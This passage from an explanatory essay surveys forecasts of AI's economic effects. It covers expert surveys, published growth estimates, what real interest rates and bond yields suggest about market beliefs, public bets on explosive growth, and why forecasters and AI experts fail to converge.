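Unemployment is a much slower indicator. Anthropic's policy framework treats a rate of about 5% as a baseline with normal-looking headline numbers and about 10% as recession-scale disruption. The unemployment rates in the modest and substantial scenarios end less than a percentage point apart, and an ordinary downturn could easily move the rate by more. Only the extreme scenario, at nearly 12%, would stand out clearly.

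GDP could mislead people about which reading is right. Another year of heavy building could raise growth without AI doing much useful work, and a collapse in AI investment could cause a recession while firms were finally learning to use AI. Something like the second case happened after the dot-com crash. Businesses cut their spending on computers and the United States went into recession in 2001, but productivity kept growing quickly for about three more years.

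## What forecasters, markets and bets say, and why the two sides do not converge

Because the economic data so far are consistent with several outcomes, much of the debate is about forecasts. The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It reports answers collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with exceptionally accurate records and 401 members of the public.

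### What economists expect even if AI surpasses people

Karger and colleagues asked how good AI would be by 2030 and, separately, what would then happen to the American economy. In their slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robots do the dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

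Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. Without assuming any one scenario, their median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year. Every other group had the same median, which is half a percentage point above the usual official and private forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year.

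They were much less certain about that scenario. A summary under the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, gives their 80% interval for growth in 2050 as 1.0% to 7.0%. If they thought growth was equally likely to fall above or below that range, they saw about a 10% chance of growth over 7%, two decades after AI had overtaken people at most tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think that, given such AI, it is unreasonable to put the chance of 30% growth by 2100 below 20%.

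Economists expected larger changes in who works and who owns wealth. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and they attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, as they last did in 1939.

Economists who expected modest growth gave reasons such as the slow spread of earlier technologies and the time it takes to build power plants. Some also expected an ageing population, trade wars and conflict to offset part of the gain, and several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. A few thought rapid progress might reduce GDP because so many people would stop working. Respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them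 doubted that American GDP would still mean much, since it is unclear whether it would include output in space.

The forecast of a 39% chance of the slow scenario now looks too high for mental work. The best agent completes 41% of the *Remote Labor Index*'s freelance projects to a client's standard, and AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Robots are still far from the rapid scenario. But even if economists raised their probability of rapid progress from 14% to 100%, their median growth forecast would rise by only one percentage point.

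Economists also seem to have moved closer to AI specialists on capability. In an earlier survey, AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was before 2050, and economists' was after 2070. In the new survey, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, and AI experts put it at 62%. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but the gap in 2026 is only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. They also found that experts disagreed more within each group than between groups.

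### Collections of forecasts

A Financial Times survey in October 2026 found economists more optimistic. Of the 94 surveyed in Asia, Europe and the United States, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity substantially in many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, according to udn's *FT訪調 學者看好AI帶動經濟成長*. Most did not expect mass unemployment. These answers are compatible with the 2.5% median, because an economist might well call half a point of extra growth substantial.

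Putting numbers in a survey question doesn't always make the answers clear. In a 2023 survey, 64% of European economists chose the answer that AI would increase world growth "to 4–6%" over the next decade, but many commented that they expected less. The survey seems to have offered no option between no change and 4–6%.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten are 1.5 percentage points or less. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 points, and the highest is 30 points, from Epoch AI's simulation.

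The low estimates are less independent than they look. Researchers at the European Central Bank and the IMF adapted Acemoglu's method. The IMF researchers and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same 23% figure as Acemoglu for the share of exposed tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate. If that figure is too low, the Acemoglu, IMF and Penn Wharton estimates are all too low for the same reason.

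Some of the high numbers aren't really predictions. Erdil, who helped build Epoch's simulation, says in a remark quoted by Cunningham that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Korinek and Suh get 18% by assuming full automation within 20 years. Still, some people at AI companies do predict such growth. Amodei has spoken of 10–15%, and Aschenbrenner, in an essay that Moll and Imas quote, wrote that the coming decade could see 30% a year "and beyond".

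### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be better evidence than a survey. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, proposed looking at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If many investors expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In the standard formula,

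real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × growth,

where *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone twice as rich values it half as much. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term real interest rates in early 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they tested the link between real rates and growth using inflation-protected bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But the American bond data begin in 1999, so they cover only about two separate ten-year periods, and some earlier research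 had found a weak or even negative relationship.

The test also works less well for intermediate probabilities. Suppose a bond would be worthless to its owner if AI killed everyone, and nearly worthless if AI made everyone very rich. A 20% chance of one or the other before the bond matures would reduce what people pay for it by at most 20%. Spread over many years, that discount changes the yearly return only slightly.

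| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Most it could add to a 10-year real rate | Most it could add to a 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth within ten years, but much weaker evidence about whether they see a one in five chance of it within 30 years.

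*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracked American government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If good news about AI made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

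In the simplest model, this would mean each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the growth Americans are used to. Other news could have raised expectations again between releases, but it is hard to believe investors reacted to better AI by expecting near-stagnation.

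Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might make the future more uncertain, which encourages people to save, though they find little sign of this. Or investors might expect the gains to go to wealthy households, who save a lot and would put some of the money into safe bonds. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect the gains from open models to be shared more widely, which would explain this pattern, but this is a guess.

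Kung and Paron offer a third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but doesn't spend much more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower return. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make American government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower ordinary yields by about 0.7 points. If they are right, good news about AI could lower yields rather than raise them, as Chow and colleagues predicted it would. Their estimate assumes that Congress wouldn't give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

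Real rates have since risen a good deal. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In late November it was about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, and the 30-year yield was 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). A November auction of ten-year bonds produced the highest real yield since 2002. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields between February and September came from higher real rates, not higher expected inflation.

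*Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom. He may be right, but the rise in yields has other possible causes. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise rates in December, governments were borrowing heavily, and AI companies were borrowing to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not the data centres ever pay off. If nothing else had changed, a one-point rise would fit investors raising their estimate of the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years from zero to at least 9%.

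Today's real interest rates aren't extraordinary. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and the growth investors were presumably hoping for didn't last.

### Putting money on it

Share prices are even harder to interpret than bond prices. Faster growth raises profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to name investments that would pay off if they were right. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. People who fear AI and people who expect it to make everyone rich both expect it to become extremely powerful, so it is hard to infer from share prices which outcome investors expect.

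Moll's bet is much more specific. In August 2026, he and four others agreed that growth would count as fast if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person was at least 15% above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. Under the terms, only humans count as people.

| Expects a year of 15% growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
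| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth is worthwhile if its chance is above 20%, and betting against it is worthwhile if the chance is lower. The bet doesn't show how far each person's estimate is from 20%. MacAskill and his allies may need to be more than 20% confident, because they would collect their winnings in a world where people were much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to them by then, they would need a chance of one in three to break even. However, MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, where the money might matter more.

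Moll could win the bet even if growth were very fast. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in a year. If the population grew by 0.5%, growth per person would be 14.8%, and Moll would still win. He would also win if the boom didn't start until 2034. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Alex Tabarrok co-writes, sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine.

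One well-known forecast can be tested much sooner. Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI would roughly double US growth to 4% in 2027, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. Even if growth reaches 4%, the building boom could account for part of it.

### Attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to get the two sides to agree. In 2022 it ran a tournament, described in Asterisk Magazine, with 89 accurate forecasters and 80 AI experts. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median forecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the median forecaster had gone down to 2.5% and the median expert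 was still at 25%.

The Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they disagree.

These results can be consistent with the 2026 survey, in which economists and AI experts gave the same median growth forecast. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* argues that the divide mostly vanishes when both sides have to give numbers, but people can agree on the most likely outcome and disagree widely about the probability of an unlikely one. Someone who sees a 25% chance of explosive growth this century and someone who sees a 2.5% chance could both expect 2.5% growth in 2030.

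### Why the arguments fail

The Asterisk essay, by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years, describes the arguments on both sides as weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and infinite growth under others, so it gives nobody much reason to change their mind. People then rely on prior beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

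Arithmetic supports this. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if explosive growth is coming as it would be otherwise. It should move someone who gives explosive growth a 25% chance to 40%, but someone at 2.5% only to about 5%. Both have responded correctly, and they are still far apart. Moving the second person to 25% would take evidence 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as otherwise. This explains why people don't converge, but not why they started so far apart. The essay also admits that calling an argument weak because it persuades nobody is partly circular.

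Moll and Imas suggest that people extrapolate from their surroundings. Someone in software whose job has changed completely in a year might expect the same everywhere, although software is only about 2% of the American economy. This could well explain some of the boldest predictions. It fits the 2026 survey less well, because people at AI companies and in AI policy had the same median growth forecast as economists, and most of the disagreement was within groups.

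Self-interest has the same problem. Companies that sell AI benefit when investors expect a boom, and Moll and Imas list motivated reasoning as another possible cause of high forecasts. May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, adds that incentives mislead critics too, since AI threatens the livelihoods of many writers and academics. These incentives are a reason to check the claims of both sides. But self-interest can't explain why Imas, who works for Google DeepMind, doubts that double-digit growth is near.

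Critics say economists rely too much on the past. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*, accuses them of "tunnel vision", but also thinks young technologists are too optimistic. Economists in the 2026 survey did appeal to historical growth rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Coey, however, thinks the divide is largely about the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

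Relying on the past is reasonable if AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter for growth. People who expect an explosion think it doesn't, because no earlier technology could replace labour in general. This explanation fits the survey best, since it implies that people who agree very capable AI is coming would still disagree about its effects. It would also explain why a year of impressive results in mathematics has done so little to settle the argument. Moll and Imas already believe that AI capabilities are exploding, but they would expect explosive economic growth only if they saw firms automating much faster or robots doing most physical work.
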